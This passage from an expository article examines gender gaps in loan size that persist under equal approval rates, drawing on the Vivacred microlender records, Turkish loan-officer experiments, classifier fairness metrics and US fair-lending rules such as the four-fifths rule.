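This lender gives women an allowance of $50,000, which amounts to a limit of about eleven times income for women and ten for men. The experiment therefore does not show unequal funding arising from one affordability rule applied to everyone. Pichler and colleagues describe the result as a bias already present in the training data. Someone who read the rule, or compared approved women's loan-to-income ratios with men's, would find the allowance without a benefit function. Comparing applicants who asked for the same sum would be less useful, because only about 1 in 160 women asks for less than $525,000 and only about 1 in 160 men asks for more.

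A small change to the design would remove the double standard. If women earned $55,000 on average instead of $50,000, the lender could apply the ten-times limit to everyone's actual request, approve half of each group and still lend women $25,000 more per applicant. The mathematical claim would still hold, as it did when incomes and requests doubled together. But women would then receive larger loans because they earned and requested more, and many people would not consider that unfair to men.

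Pichler and colleagues use their example, which they call simplistic, to show that equal error rates don't guarantee a fair allocation of resources. The simulation shows only that equal error rates don't guarantee an equal allocation. Calling the unequal allocation unfair requires a separate argument for why women and men should receive the same average sum when they ask for different amounts.

### Working hours and the cost of interest

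Two further experiments use benefits other than the loan amount. In one, Pichler and colleagues used the Adult data again to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They set the benefit at 100 for a prediction of high income, minus the hours the person works each week, reasoning that earning well in fewer hours makes people happier. Their method gave the best combination of accuracy and equal benefit, but approval parity, which here equalizes the rate of high-income predictions, performed about as well.

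The formula suggests why. A correction can change the prediction but not the hours, so the difference in hours between the groups stays fixed. Suppose men work six hours a week more than women. The groups' average benefits are then equal when the model predicts high incomes for men at a rate six percentage points above women's. If the uncorrected model has a larger difference than that, gradually tightening approval parity will bring the difference to six points before it reaches zero. This fits Pichler and colleagues' finding that the gap in benefit nearly vanished at one level of accuracy and grew on either side of it. The benefit is hard to interpret, since predicting someone's income does not change their pay or hours.

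The remaining experiment also concerns loans and uses Financial Risk for Loan Approval, a dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle. Ecosyste.ms' *Financial Loan DataScience Notebook* (2024) lists the dataset as synthetic, so neither of Pichler and colleagues' lending experiments involves real borrowers. The notebook also lists 20,000 records, whereas Pichler and colleagues give 48,842 as the size of all their datasets.

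This time the benefit of an approved loan is its estimated return minus the interest. The return is a percentage of the loan that depends on its purpose (12 percent for education, 8 percent for a home, 2 percent for a car), with small bonuses for a higher degree, a job and long tenure. The interest rate runs from 4 percent for the best credit scores to 18 percent for the worst, and is multiplied by the length of the loan. Subtracting the interest accounts for the burden of a loan, which its dollar amount doesn't show. *When fairness metrics fail* (2024) makes a similar point with mortgages, where equal approval rates leave a group with more defaults worse off.

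The numbers produce odd results, however. The highest return is 16 percent, for an employed borrower with a doctorate and long tenure who takes out an education loan. At 4 percent a year, interest exceeds that return after four years. A home loan returns at most 12 percent, so even a borrower with an excellent credit score is worse off after three years. By this formula, most ordinary mortgages would make their borrowers unhappy, and a group could catch up in average benefit by having more of its applications denied.

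On the validation data, the happiness constraint was the most accurate method at the smallest gap in benefit. On the test data, no method eliminated the gap, but the happiness constraint was still the most accurate as the gap approached zero. This advantage is modest, because Pichler and colleagues scored every method on the gap in benefit, which only the happiness constraint was designed to reduce.

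Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that their framework equalizes averages and may not account for people whose interests differ from those of their group. It also requires a classifier that outputs probabilities and chooses from a finite list of decisions, so it does not directly cover a lender that sets the loan amount on a continuous scale. This rules out a gentler correction in the simulation, in which the lender would approve the same women but give each of them $50,000 less than she requested. Funding would then be equal, accuracy would stay at 82 percent and no woman would lose her loan. A lender could come close to this within the framework by treating a few fixed loan sizes as separate decisions, provided the smaller loan was still enough to buy the house.

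## A Brazilian microlender with equal approval rates and smaller loans for women

Vivacred, a non-profit lender in Rio de Janeiro, approved women and men at almost the same rate but lent women about a fifth less per applicant. It made its first loan in 1997 in Rocinha, a favela (a poor, informally built neighborhood). Its clients were shopkeepers, craftspeople and other owners of very small businesses, and nearly all the loans went to individuals. Isabelle Agier describes the lender in *Microfinance in Brazil and the specific case of Vivacred*, a chapter of her 2010 thesis. Riskier clients paid the same interest as everyone else, 3.9 percent a month, so Vivacred limited its risk mainly through how much it lent them.

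Agier and the economist Ariane Szafarz studied the lender's records from 1997 to 2007. Unlike most lending data, the records include the amount each applicant asked for. In their main study, *Who is responsible for Gender-specific Loan Size?*, they compared 33,850 applications, about half of them from women, and adjusted all amounts for inflation.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 94.4% | 94.6% |
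| Mean request (reais) | 1,526 | 1,254 |
| Credit per applicant (reais) | 1,074 | 846 |
| Share of requested money granted | 70.4% | 67.5% |

Vivacred would pass tests of approval parity. Its approval rate is only 0.2 percentage points higher for women than for men, and Agier and Szafarz also found no significant difference in approval between women and men in similar circumstances.

Approval rates also leave out most of the money Vivacred withheld. It withheld about 30 percent of the money men requested, and the reported averages imply that only a fifth of this came from denials and the rest from approving loans for less than the applicant wanted. The proportions for women are nearly the same.

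Agier and Szafarz reported the same pattern from about 34,000 applications in *Microfinance and Gender* (*World Development*, 2013). They found no gender bias in denials, but a gap in loan size that grew with the scale of the borrower's project.

### Splitting the 228 reais

Credit per applicant equals the mean request multiplied by the share of requested money granted. If women had made the same requests but received the men's share, 70.4 percent, they would have averaged 883 reais instead of 846. The remaining gap of 191 reais would have come entirely from their smaller requests. By this calculation, smaller requests account for 84 percent of the 228-real gap, and the smaller share granted accounts for 16 percent. (Equalizing the requests first, and then the shares, gives about 80 and 20 percent.)

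This simple split accounts only for what applicants asked for, but the women's businesses were also smaller, with average profits of 809 reais against 1,026 for men's, and had fewer employees. Agier and Szafarz therefore used regressions to estimate the difference between women and men who were similar in other recorded respects. Their controls included age, marital status, household income, profits, staff, sector, guarantors, the purpose of the loan and past dealings with Vivacred.

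With these controls, women received 93 reais less than men. When Agier and Szafarz also held the requested amount equal, the gap fell to 32 reais, about 3 percent of the average loan. Those 32 reais were worth between 9 and 19 US dollars at the exchange rates of the period.

Of the original 228 reais, about 135 are associated with recorded differences between the applicants and 61 with smaller requests from women in similar circumstances. The other 32 remain after accounting for both. The simple split attributes a similar sum to the lender, 37 reais, but the agreement is partly luck. The simple split assumes that a woman would have received 70 centavos more for each extra real she requested, whereas the regression estimates 57 centavos and also adjusts for the size of her business.

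The gap of 32 reais is the best evidence in the data that Vivacred treated women differently, though unrecorded differences between applicants could account for some of the gap. For example, the records lack the guarantor's income before 2005. When Agier and Szafarz added it for the later years, the gap shrank slightly but remained significant.

### Loan officers and a committee of one

A loan officer met each applicant, examined the business and proposed an amount. The proposal went to a "credit committee" of one person, either the branch manager or a senior loan officer. Because Vivacred recorded the request, the proposal and the final loan, Agier and Szafarz could estimate how much of the gap arose at each stage. They attributed 65.3 percent of the gap between similar men and women to women's smaller requests, 27.3 percent to the officers' proposals and 7.4 percent to the committee.

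The lender's part of the gap was 53.5 percent for first-time applicants and 25.9 percent for returning clients. In a companion article, *Subjectivity in credit allocation to micro-entrepreneurs*, Agier and Szafarz (2013) concluded that the subjective part of the gap was due almost exclusively to loan officers.

The loan officer's gender made little difference on average. Agier and Szafarz, in *Is There a Glass Ceiling in Loan Size for female borrower?*, estimated that women received about 27 reais less than similar men when a man handled the application and 33 reais less when a woman did. The gap between these two estimates is well within the margin of error. Female officers were relatively generous to women who requested small loans and stricter with women who requested large ones.

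### How a mild bias can leave approvals equal

Agier and Szafarz built a model of an officer who dislikes lending to women, following the economist Gary Becker's treatment of prejudice as a cost. The officer chooses a loan to maximize

expected repayment − loan × (1 + c + δ),

where c is the lender's cost of funds and δ is the officer's bias, which is zero for male applicants. The bias works like an extra charge on every real lent to a woman.

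A borrower's business has either a good period or a bad one. A small loan is safe, because the borrower can repay it with interest even after a bad period. If the officer offers a larger loan, the extra money comes back only after a good period. With r for the interest and π for the chance of a bad period, each extra real is worth lending if

(1 − π) × (1 + r) ≥ 1 + c + δ.

Suppose the interest over the life of the loan is 30 percent and the cost of funds is 10 percent. A man gets the large loan if his chance of a bad period is at most 15.4 percent. If the officer's bias is 0.1, a woman gets it only if her chance is at most 7.7 percent. At a 10 percent chance, a man receives the large loan and a woman receives the small one. At a 20 percent chance, both receive the small loan.

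The officer in this example approves everyone. A small loan to a woman earns 30 percent against costs of 10 percent and a bias of 10 percent, so the officer still does better by lending than by refusing. The officer would deny women only if the bias exceeded 20 percent, and would then deny all of them. In this model, comparing approval rates can therefore show a strong prejudice but not a mild one.

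Agier and Szafarz call the result a glass ceiling, and write that a woman could not get the larger loan however much her prospects improved. Their equations do not support a claim that strong. In the example, a woman with a 5 percent chance of a bad period gets the large loan despite the bias. The officer holds women to a stricter standard, which harms those whose risk is between 7.7 and 15.4 percent.

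### The gap for a 10,000-real request

To look for the effect in Vivacred's records, Agier and Szafarz used the size of the request as a proxy for a business's expected earnings. They fitted two versions of the regression. In the first, loan size rises linearly with the request, at a rate that can differ between women and men. In the second, the relationship can also curve, and the curve can differ by gender. The coefficients imply the following gaps in loan size between a man and a woman who request the same amount and are otherwise average.

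| Requested amount (reais) | Gap with straight lines (reais) | Gap with curves (reais) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 35 | about 0 |
| 3,000 | 220 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 1,030 | 2,570 |

The gap grows with the request in both versions, but its size differs between them, and they fit the records almost equally well. The straight lines account for 73.1 percent of the variation in loan sizes and the curves for 73.3 percent. The average request was about 1,400 reais, so 10,000 is nearly seven standard deviations above it. Few applicants can have asked for that much, and the estimates for them depend heavily on the shape of the line that Agier and Szafarz chose.

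A comparison by type of business gives some support that does not depend on the shape. In *The Curse of the Trustworthier Sex*, Agier and Szafarz ran the regression separately for twelve types of business. Street peddlers were the largest group and had small loans, and women among them received only 2 reais less than similar men. The gap was 68 reais among shop owners and 111 among people running schools. It did not follow the share of women in each trade. Women owned about four in five clothing businesses and four in five schools, but of the two, only schools had a significant gap, and their owners asked for larger loans.

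### Repayment and the applicants nobody could follow

Women repaid Vivacred slightly more reliably than men did, so their repayment record gave the lender no commercial reason to lend them less. Agier and Szafarz (2011), in *Credit to Women Entrepreneurs*, counted a loan as defaulted once a payment was 180 days late. By that definition, 3.0 percent of loans to men and 2.7 percent of loans to women defaulted, a difference that could be due to chance. The lender lost an average of 2.8 percent of the loan on men and 2.3 percent on women, a statistically significant difference. With controls, the gap in losses grew to between 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points.

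Agier and Szafarz concluded that the lender discriminated. They relied on a rule that Ferguson and Peters proposed in 1995, under which it is a sign of a double standard if a group gets worse terms than another despite repaying at least as well. Further evidence was that a client with a female guarantor received about 32 reais less than one with a male guarantor, although the guarantor's gender had no significant effect on losses.

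But the rule compares averages, and a lender deciding how much to offer should care about the risk on the last *real* it lends. Vivacred could have applied the same limit on that risk to everyone and still had lower average losses on women, if more of them were very safe borrowers. Women's better repayment rules out the simplest commercial excuse for their smaller loans, but it doesn't establish prejudice by itself.

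Vivacred had higher losses on clients who received a smaller fraction of what they had asked for. Agier and Szafarz infer that underfunded projects are harder to repay, which would make women's repayment record more impressive, since the lender cut their requests more. But officers may also have cut the requests of applicants who looked risky and would have defaulted more often whatever they received.

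By these figures, Vivacred nearly satisfies predictive parity, since 97.0 percent of loans to men and 97.3 percent of loans to women avoided default. Equalized odds is harder to check because nobody observed whether denied applicants would have repaid. Agier and Szafarz used a standard statistical correction for having repayment data only on approved loans, but it adjusts the estimated differences between groups and does not reveal whether any denied applicant would have repaid.

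The approval and default rates still limit how much the true positive rates for men and women can differ. Of every 1,000 applications from men, Vivacred approved 944, and about 28 of these loans defaulted. The true positive rate for men was 94 percent if all 56 denied applicants would have repaid, and 100 percent if none would have. The range for women is almost identical, so the two groups' rates can differ by at most about 6 percentage points, which is within the 10 points that researchers commonly accept.

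Vivacred's false positive rate for men, the share of would-be defaulters it approved, could be anywhere from about a third to 100 percent. It would be about a third (28 of 84) if every denied man would have defaulted, and 100 percent (28 of 28) if every denied man would have repaid. The range for women is also about a third to 100 percent. Vivacred is therefore a real case of equal approval rates with unequal loans, but nobody can say whether its error rates were also equal.

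### Why women asked for less

The average woman asked for 272 reais less than the average man. Among applicants with similar recorded characteristics, the difference was 107 reais, so about 60 percent of the gap is associated with business size and the other recorded characteristics. A smaller business may need less money. Women were also somewhat less likely to borrow to invest in equipment or premises, and more likely to borrow for daily running costs.

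Agier and Szafarz considered several explanations for the other 107 reais. Women might have had different projects, although the controls for profits, sector and loan purpose should have captured much of that. They might have been more cautious about debt, as psychological studies of financial decisions suggest. Or they might have expected the lender to cut their requests and adjusted in advance.

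The records contain a hint of such adjustment. Women applying for the first time requested 1,334 reais on average, and returning women requested 1,209, or 125 less. Among men, the difference was only 27 reais. First-time applicants received on average 59.6 percent of their request among women and 61.7 percent among men, but for returning clients the figures were 81.0 and 81.3 percent. This is what one would expect if women learned how much Vivacred would lend them and stopped asking for more.

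This evidence is weak, though, because it compares different people. About a third of first-time borrowers never took a second loan. If women with larger projects were especially likely to leave, perhaps because the lender had disappointed them, the average request among returning women would fall even if no woman asked for less than before. Following the same women over several loans would help show whether they lowered their requests or whether women with larger projects left.

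Women's loans appear to have grown more slowly than men's, but estimates of the gap vary. In the thesis, each previous loan added about 34 reais to a man's next loan and 26 to a woman's, with requests held equal. In the 2011 paper, the difference was about 3 reais and barely distinguishable from chance. If the slower growth is real, returning women had a reason to lower their expectations even though they had repaid.

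Loan officers may also have influenced the requests directly. The data begin with the formal application and exclude applications that clients canceled or that never reached the committee. Agier and Szafarz point out that an early conversation with an officer might discourage someone from continuing. An officer could also persuade a woman who wanted 1,500 reais to write 1,200 on the form. If Vivacred then granted all 1,200, the data would not include the reduction of 300 reais.

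Women therefore did not necessarily freely choose the 84 percent of the gap that came through their loan requests. This matters to anyone who thinks a lender owes applicants only a fair answer to their requests. Agier and Szafarz write that women were "responsible" for about two thirds of the gap between similar applicants, but acknowledge that some of the women's requests may have been a response to the lender.

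To find out, researchers would need to ask people how much they wanted to borrow before they spoke to an officer, and to include people who never applied. The Vivacred data include neither. They also don't record race, so researchers cannot tell whether Black women's loans differed from white women's.

### Later evidence

Few studies have directly followed up on the Vivacred result. Salgado and Aires (2018) cited it in their study of Brazilian microcredit and noted that research in Brazil had not yet explored in depth how loan size relates to the borrower's gender.

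*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) found a similar combination of equal offers and smaller loans for women at a large commercial bank in Peru, which tested a new screening method in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners answered questions about their personality, reasoning and honesty, and the bank turned the answers into a score. Applicants who scored above a set threshold automatically received an offer whose size depended on the score. A loan officer decided on those who scored below it.

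Arraiz and colleagues compared women and men whose scores were close to the threshold. When an officer decided, about 80 percent of both groups received an offer. Within six months, 48 percent of the men took out a new loan from some lender, and women were about 18 percentage points less likely to do so. The women who did borrow received smaller loans. Where approval was automatic, neither difference was statistically significant. They conclude that limiting officers' discretion can remove gender bias.

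The evidence on loan size is much less certain than that conclusion. It comes from 187 borrowers on both sides of the threshold. When officers decided, women's loans were an estimated 45 percent or so smaller than men's, with a margin of error from 71 percent smaller to 3 percent larger. Arraiz and colleagues report 61 percent because they read a difference in logarithms of 0.606 directly as a percentage. The estimated change in the gap at the threshold is also too imprecise to show that automation reduced the gap.

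That comparison included loans from any lender, because many applicants used the bank's offer to borrow elsewhere. Among the 60 loans known to come from the bank, women's were also smaller, but the difference was not statistically significant. The Peruvian data also don't include the amounts people asked for. Women who received less may have wanted less, and the data can't be adjusted for this. At Vivacred, adjusting for the amount requested reduced the gap from 93 reais to 32.

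Repayment patterns were similar at the two lenders. In Peru, women near the threshold were about 6 percentage points less likely than men, with controls, to have overdue debt two years after applying. Part of that difference may be because fewer women had borrowed. But women were also less likely to have overdue debt above the threshold, where they took out loans at rates similar to men's.

Vivacred's equal approval rates are a less general finding than its smaller loans for women. Arraiz and colleagues cite several studies in which lenders approved women's businesses less often than similar businesses owned by men. They also suggest that the Peruvian officers' inexperience with small businesses may have increased their bias, so the gap may be smaller at an established lender. Vivacred's gap is much smaller than Peru's and more precisely estimated, but both come from comparing women and men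 who differed in ways the lender may have noticed and the data did not record. Experiments can rule out such differences by giving loan officers identical applications under a woman's or a man's name.

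## Turkish loan officers and identical applications

If researchers randomly put a woman's or a man's name on the same application, the finances and the requested amount stay fixed, so a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the lender. But this method measures only how the lender responds to the applicant's gender, and would not reveal a rule that is harsh on the kinds of business women tend to own.

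Brock and De Haas (2019), in *Gender discrimination in small business lending*, ran an experiment with 334 employees of a large Turkish bank (192 loan officers and 142 supervisors). They used 100 real applications from small firms that had never borrowed from the bank. Fifty of the firms later repaid their loans, 25 defaulted, and the bank had turned down the other 25. Each employee reviewed four files, two under common women's names, such as Ayse, and two under men's, such as Mehmet. About 13 employees saw each file, roughly half of them with a woman's name.

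The employees decided whether to approve the application, how much to offer, and whether to require a guarantor, someone who takes legal responsibility for the debt if the borrower fails to pay. They earned ten points for each review and five more for approving a loan that the firm had repaid, and lost five for approving one that had defaulted. They could exchange the points for prizes. Approving a loan therefore raised their expected points whenever the chance of repayment was above 50 percent, a much lower threshold than the 86 percent in the textbook example. The guarantor decision did not affect their points.

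### What "unconditional approval" means

Brock and De Haas write that "unconditional approval rates" were the same for women and men. They count as approved every application that the employee did not reject outright, including those where approval depended on finding a guarantor. The first two rows of this table come from their estimates, and the third is calculated from them.

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
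|---|---|---|
| Approved, with or without a guarantor | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Share of approvals that required a guarantor | 23.6% | 29.9% |
| Approved without a guarantor | 46% | 43% |

Allowing for the margin of error, the approval rate for women ranges from 4 points below the rate for men to 5.5 points above it, so the experiment could have missed a small bias but probably not one of 10 points. An auditor who counted only approvals without a guarantor would find a gap of about 3 points, which is also within the 10 points that researchers commonly accept.

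Error rates were roughly equal too. Nobody could check this at Vivacred, but here the outcomes of 75 files were known. The employees approved 72 percent of the loans that firms had repaid and 53 percent of those that had defaulted, and the name on the file made no large difference to either figure. The 2019 paper mentions one exception, that employees were slightly worse at recognizing good loans when the file had a woman's name on it.

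The amounts offered did not differ significantly either. The employees offered the full amount the firm requested in 60 percent of cases, and women did not get larger loans in return for providing guarantors. An auditor who calculated credit per applicant from these offers would therefore miss the difference in treatment, as would one who compared approval rates.

### How certain the guarantor gap is

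The gap in guarantor requirements is 6.3 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 0.4 to 12 points. The 2019 paper reported a gap of 7 points and said employees were 30 percent more likely to require a guarantor from a woman than from a man. *Discriminatory Lending* (Brock and De Haas, 2020), a later version revised in 2021 and published in 2023, gives 26 percent. Both figures come from the same decisions, but the later version's main estimate uses fewer statistical controls.

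Employees faced the guarantor question only for applications they had approved, and the files approved under women's names may have differed from those approved under men's. When Brock and De Haas allowed for this, the range of plausible gaps just included zero.

The employees also reviewed a second set of four files, some without the credit score and some without colleagues' comments. In a March 2021 draft of *Discriminatory Lending*, Brock and De Haas report a gap of 3.6 points for this round, which is small enough to be due to chance. The gap averages roughly 5 points across the two rounds, so there was probably a bias, but it may have been smaller than the headline figure.

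### Which employees asked for guarantors, and from whom

Younger and more junior employees accounted for most of the gap in the first round, as did those with a stronger implicit bias. Brock and De Haas measured implicit bias with a timed word-sorting task. In one pairing, words for men shared a button with words like "office", and words for women shared a button with words like "kitchen". In the other, the pairs were switched. Employees who sorted faster with the first pairing were scored as associating careers with men. By this measure, 87 percent of the employees had some bias, and women had more than men.

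| Employees compared | Extra guarantor requirements for women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under 36 / 36 and over | 12.0 / 1.3 |
| Loan officers / supervisors | 11.8 / −3.6 |
| Stronger / weaker implicit bias | 10.4 / 1.6 |
| Women / men | 7.3 / 7.1 |

These comparisons are less reliable than the overall result, because each uses only part of a sample of 814 approvals. The groups also overlap, since supervisors tend to be older. A machine-learning analysis of all the traits together found that implicit bias, age and experience mattered most and rank mattered little. In industries where men own most of the firms, the gap was 15 points in the March 2021 draft and 10 in the December revision. Brock and De Haas registered the trial in 2022, five years after collecting the data, so no public plan shows which comparisons they had intended to make.

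Employees required guarantors for good applications less often under men's names than under women's. Under men's names, they required one for 20 percent of the loans that firms had repaid, 29 percent of those that had defaulted and 33 percent of the applications the bank had declined. Under women's names, they required one for 30 percent of the repaid loans, about the same as for defaulted loans under men's names. Yet the employees also estimated each firm's chance of repayment and gave the same estimates under either name, so they do not seem to have thought that women were riskier.

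Even if the true positive rate was equal, with employees approving 72 percent of the repaid loans under either name, a man with a sound business had about a 58 percent chance of approval without a guarantor, and a woman with the same business had about a 50 percent chance.

### How a condition reduces credit without changing approvals

A guarantor requirement can prevent an applicant from getting a loan. Brock and De Haas surveyed 208 Turkish businesswomen, and 47 percent said that a bank had rejected them at least once because they could not or would not provide a guarantor. The respondents used a free online business service, so they may not be typical, and there was no matching survey of men.

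Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women, each for $20,000. It approves 600 in each group and requires a guarantor from 24 percent of the approved men and 30 percent of the approved women. A third of the men who need a guarantor cannot find one and lose the loan. The table gives two possibilities for women.

| | Men | Women, if a third find no guarantor | Women, if two thirds find none |
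|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Must find a guarantor | 144 | 180 | 180 |
| Lose the loan | 48 | 60 | 120 |
| Loans made | 552 | 540 | 480 |
| Credit taken up per applicant | $11,040 | $10,800 | $9,600 |

The approval rate is 60 percent in every column, and the bank offers $12,000 per applicant in every column. The credit that applicants actually take up is

approval rate × (1 − g × f) × mean loan,

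where g is the share of approved applicants who must find a guarantor and f is the share of those who fail. If women find guarantors as easily as men do, the extra requirements reduce their credit by only about 2 percent. If they fail twice as often, the gap is 13 percent, and two thirds of it would remain even if the bank asked women for guarantors no more often than men. The experiment measured g but not f, so it cannot show how much credit Turkish women lose.

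The loss appears in the bank's statistics only if the bank waits until the guarantor has signed before recording an approval. Women's approval rate in the last column then falls to 48 percent, and a test of approval parity would reveal the problem.

The guarantor requirement also burdens borrowers who can meet it. Nearly half the women in the survey said that a guarantor often or always expects help in return. For a hypothetical 500,000-lira loan at 16 percent interest, respondents were willing to pay an average of about 5 percentage points more, or 25,000 lira a year, to avoid needing a guarantor. A benefit function could subtract this cost from the value of an approval, as Pichler and colleagues subtracted interest. A 6-point higher chance of needing a guarantor would then cost approved women an average of about 0.3 percentage points of interest. This average hides how unevenly the burden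 falls, since most women would pay nothing extra and some would lose the loan.

A bank that asks an applicant for a guarantor risks losing them to another lender. The employees in the experiment faced no such risk, so they may have asked for guarantors more readily than they do at work. At the bank, a supervisor also reviews each loan officer's recommendation and could drop the requirement. On the other hand, the experiment left out the first meeting with the applicant, where an officer could discourage someone from applying.

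Banks elsewhere may behave differently. Brock and De Haas cite Italian research in which women had to provide guarantees more often than men, and research from the United States that found no gender discrimination in small-business lending. According to the World Bank's *Is your bank officer gender-biased?*, 58 percent of loans to businesses managed by women in Turkey required collateral in 2019, compared with 37 percent for those managed by men. These figures do not adjust for differences between the businesses.

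### Two million lira and four firms

Another experiment in Turkey directly measured loan size. Alibhai, Donald and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in SME Lending*, asked 77 loan officers from different bank branches to divide as much as 2 million lira (about $350,000) among four fictional food manufacturers. Two of the firms were risky and two were safer, and each pair had one female and one male owner.

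On average, the two men together received 78,052 lira, or about $14,000, more than the two women, a difference of about $7,000 per application. Alibhai and colleagues describe women's loans as $14,000 lower on average, but that figure is the difference between totals for two firms. The reported p-value of 0.027 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9,000 to 147,000 lira for the total gap. If the researchers tested only for a disadvantage to women, as their description suggests, the interval just includes zero.

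Alibhai and colleagues classed 35 percent of the officers as biased, but they counted anyone who gave the men more than the women, even by a single lira. They do not report how many officers gave the women more. An unbiased officer who divided the money unevenly for other reasons could easily meet their definition of biased.

More seriously, the applications were not identical. About 90 percent of the gap came from the safer pair, where Mehmet Kaya's firm had 20 percent more assets than Ayşe Yılmaz's and less debt relative to its equity, while hers had slightly higher sales and more employees. The paper does not say whether the names were ever swapped. An officer who cared about assets and debt could have given Kaya more without considering gender. Brock and De Haas avoided this problem by showing every file under both male and female names, and they found no significant gap in amounts.

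The study also does not show equal approval rates alongside unequal loans. Officers could reject a firm by giving it nothing, but Alibhai and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The officers estimated that their branches approved 64 percent of small-business applications overall and 47 percent of those from women-owned firms. Only about half of the 150 selected branches took part, which adds to the uncertainty. The result is weak evidence of bias by itself, but it is a reason to run a better test of loan size.

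### What a classifier would learn from these decisions

A classifier trained to predict the Turkish employees' approvals would learn that gender makes almost no difference. It would learn nothing about guarantors, because "approved" covers approvals both with and without a guarantor requirement. If the bank used the classifier for approvals and let its staff set the conditions, the classifier would pass a fairness test and women would still face the extra guarantor requirement.

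A second model trained to predict guarantor requirements would copy the employees' bias and apply their average behavior to everyone, including women whose files would otherwise have gone to an unbiased supervisor. A cutoff could widen the disparity. Suppose the model predicts a 24 percent chance of a guarantor requirement for a man and 30 percent for a woman with the same file. If the bank requires a guarantor whenever the prediction exceeds 27 percent, only the woman needs one.

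Removing the applicant's name would solve this in the experimental data, where nothing else in the file reveals the randomly assigned gender. But real records contain other clues to gender, such as the industry. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues note in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that lending algorithms typically exclude gender and race but can still inadvertently favor some groups.

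A model that predicts repayment would not copy the employees' demands for guarantors, but guarantors could still distort its predictions. Suppose 90 percent of borrowers repay without a guarantor and 95 percent with one. If 30 percent of women and 24 percent of men have guarantors, 91.5 percent of women and 91.2 percent of men would repay. A model that ignored guarantors would slightly overestimate how often women repay without one. Its data would also omit women who could not find a required guarantor, since they would have no repayment record.

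The choice of what to predict can remove a bias as well as preserve it. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) found that loan examiners at a British lender were biased against immigrants and older applicants, but not against women. The lender rewarded examiners for short-term results. A rule based on predicted long-run profit could have eliminated the bias and raised profits.

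Automated lenders can also approve groups fairly and give them different terms. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019) found no discrimination in approvals by online mortgage lenders in the United States, but they found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. In the 2022 version of the study, they found that the gap in rates on mortgages backed by government-sponsored companies was about as large at online lenders as at traditional ones.

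## United States fair-lending practice and the Apple Card

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction", including the size of a loan as well as the decision to approve it. The act at first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulators and lenders have mostly looked for discrimination in approval rates and interest rates, so they can miss it in loan amounts.

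### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender commits disparate treatment when it bases a decision on a protected characteristic, for example by requiring a guarantor from a woman but not from a man with the same finances. Disparate impact arises, even without proof that the lender meant to discriminate, when a policy that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the lender cannot justify it.

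Disparate impact comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and aptitude tests for certain jobs. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they measured the ability to do the work. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board applied the same idea to credit in Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. The official commentary later gave the example of an income requirement for overdraft credit that leads a lender to reject women and minority applicants more often.

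*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact case. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular policy disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting repayment. Even then, the lender loses if the plaintiff can point to a less discriminatory policy that would serve that need about as well.

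These steps would probably not help group A in the example where group B requested and received loans twice as large. The lender gave every approved applicant the full amount requested, so group A would have trouble naming a policy that caused the gap. A lender like Vivacred, which let its officers cut requests at their discretion, would be easier to challenge. United States regulators brought many cases against lenders that gave staff or car dealers similar discretion over interest rates.

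### The four-fifths rule and the standardized mean difference

Someone also has to decide how large a disparity must be before it matters. For approvals, lenders commonly use the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Advisers to a California employment commission devised this threshold in the early 1970s, and four federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on how employers select workers. The agencies treated it as a rule of thumb. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it involved very few people. Lenders borrowed the threshold, although it appears in neither ECOA nor Regulation B.

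The invented lender in the first table approves 78 percent of group A and 66 percent of group B. The ratio of those rates is 0.85, so the lender passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap of 12 percentage points is above the 10 points that researchers commonly accept. A lender that approves 10 percent of one group and 7 percent of another has a gap of only 3 points but a ratio of 0.7, so it fails the four-fifths rule. Counting denials instead of approvals can also change the result. With approval rates of 95 and 90 percent, the ratio is 0.95, which passes, but the lender denies the second group twice as often.

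For interest rates and fees, lenders use the standardized mean difference:

(mean for one group − mean for the other) / standard deviation.

If one group pays 9 percent on average, the other pays 8 percent and the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, the averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, statisticians often call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

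The formula works equally well for loan sizes, and Caro and colleagues list credit limits among its uses. In the earlier example, a lender with perfect foresight approved half of each group but made most of its $30,000 loans to group A and most of its $10,000 loans to group B. The adverse impact ratio is exactly 1, but approved applicants received an average of $26,000 in group A and $14,000 in group B. The standard deviation across all the loans is $10,000, so the standardized mean difference is 1.2. A lender that already calculates this figure for prices could find such a gap by running the same calculation on loan amounts.

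Applying the four-fifths threshold to amounts lent would also change whether some lenders pass. Vivacred's adverse impact ratio was above 0.99, but women's credit per applicant was 79 percent of men's, just below the threshold. No regulation sets a threshold for credit per applicant, and the raw ratio partly reflects women's smaller requests.

### What regulators have counted

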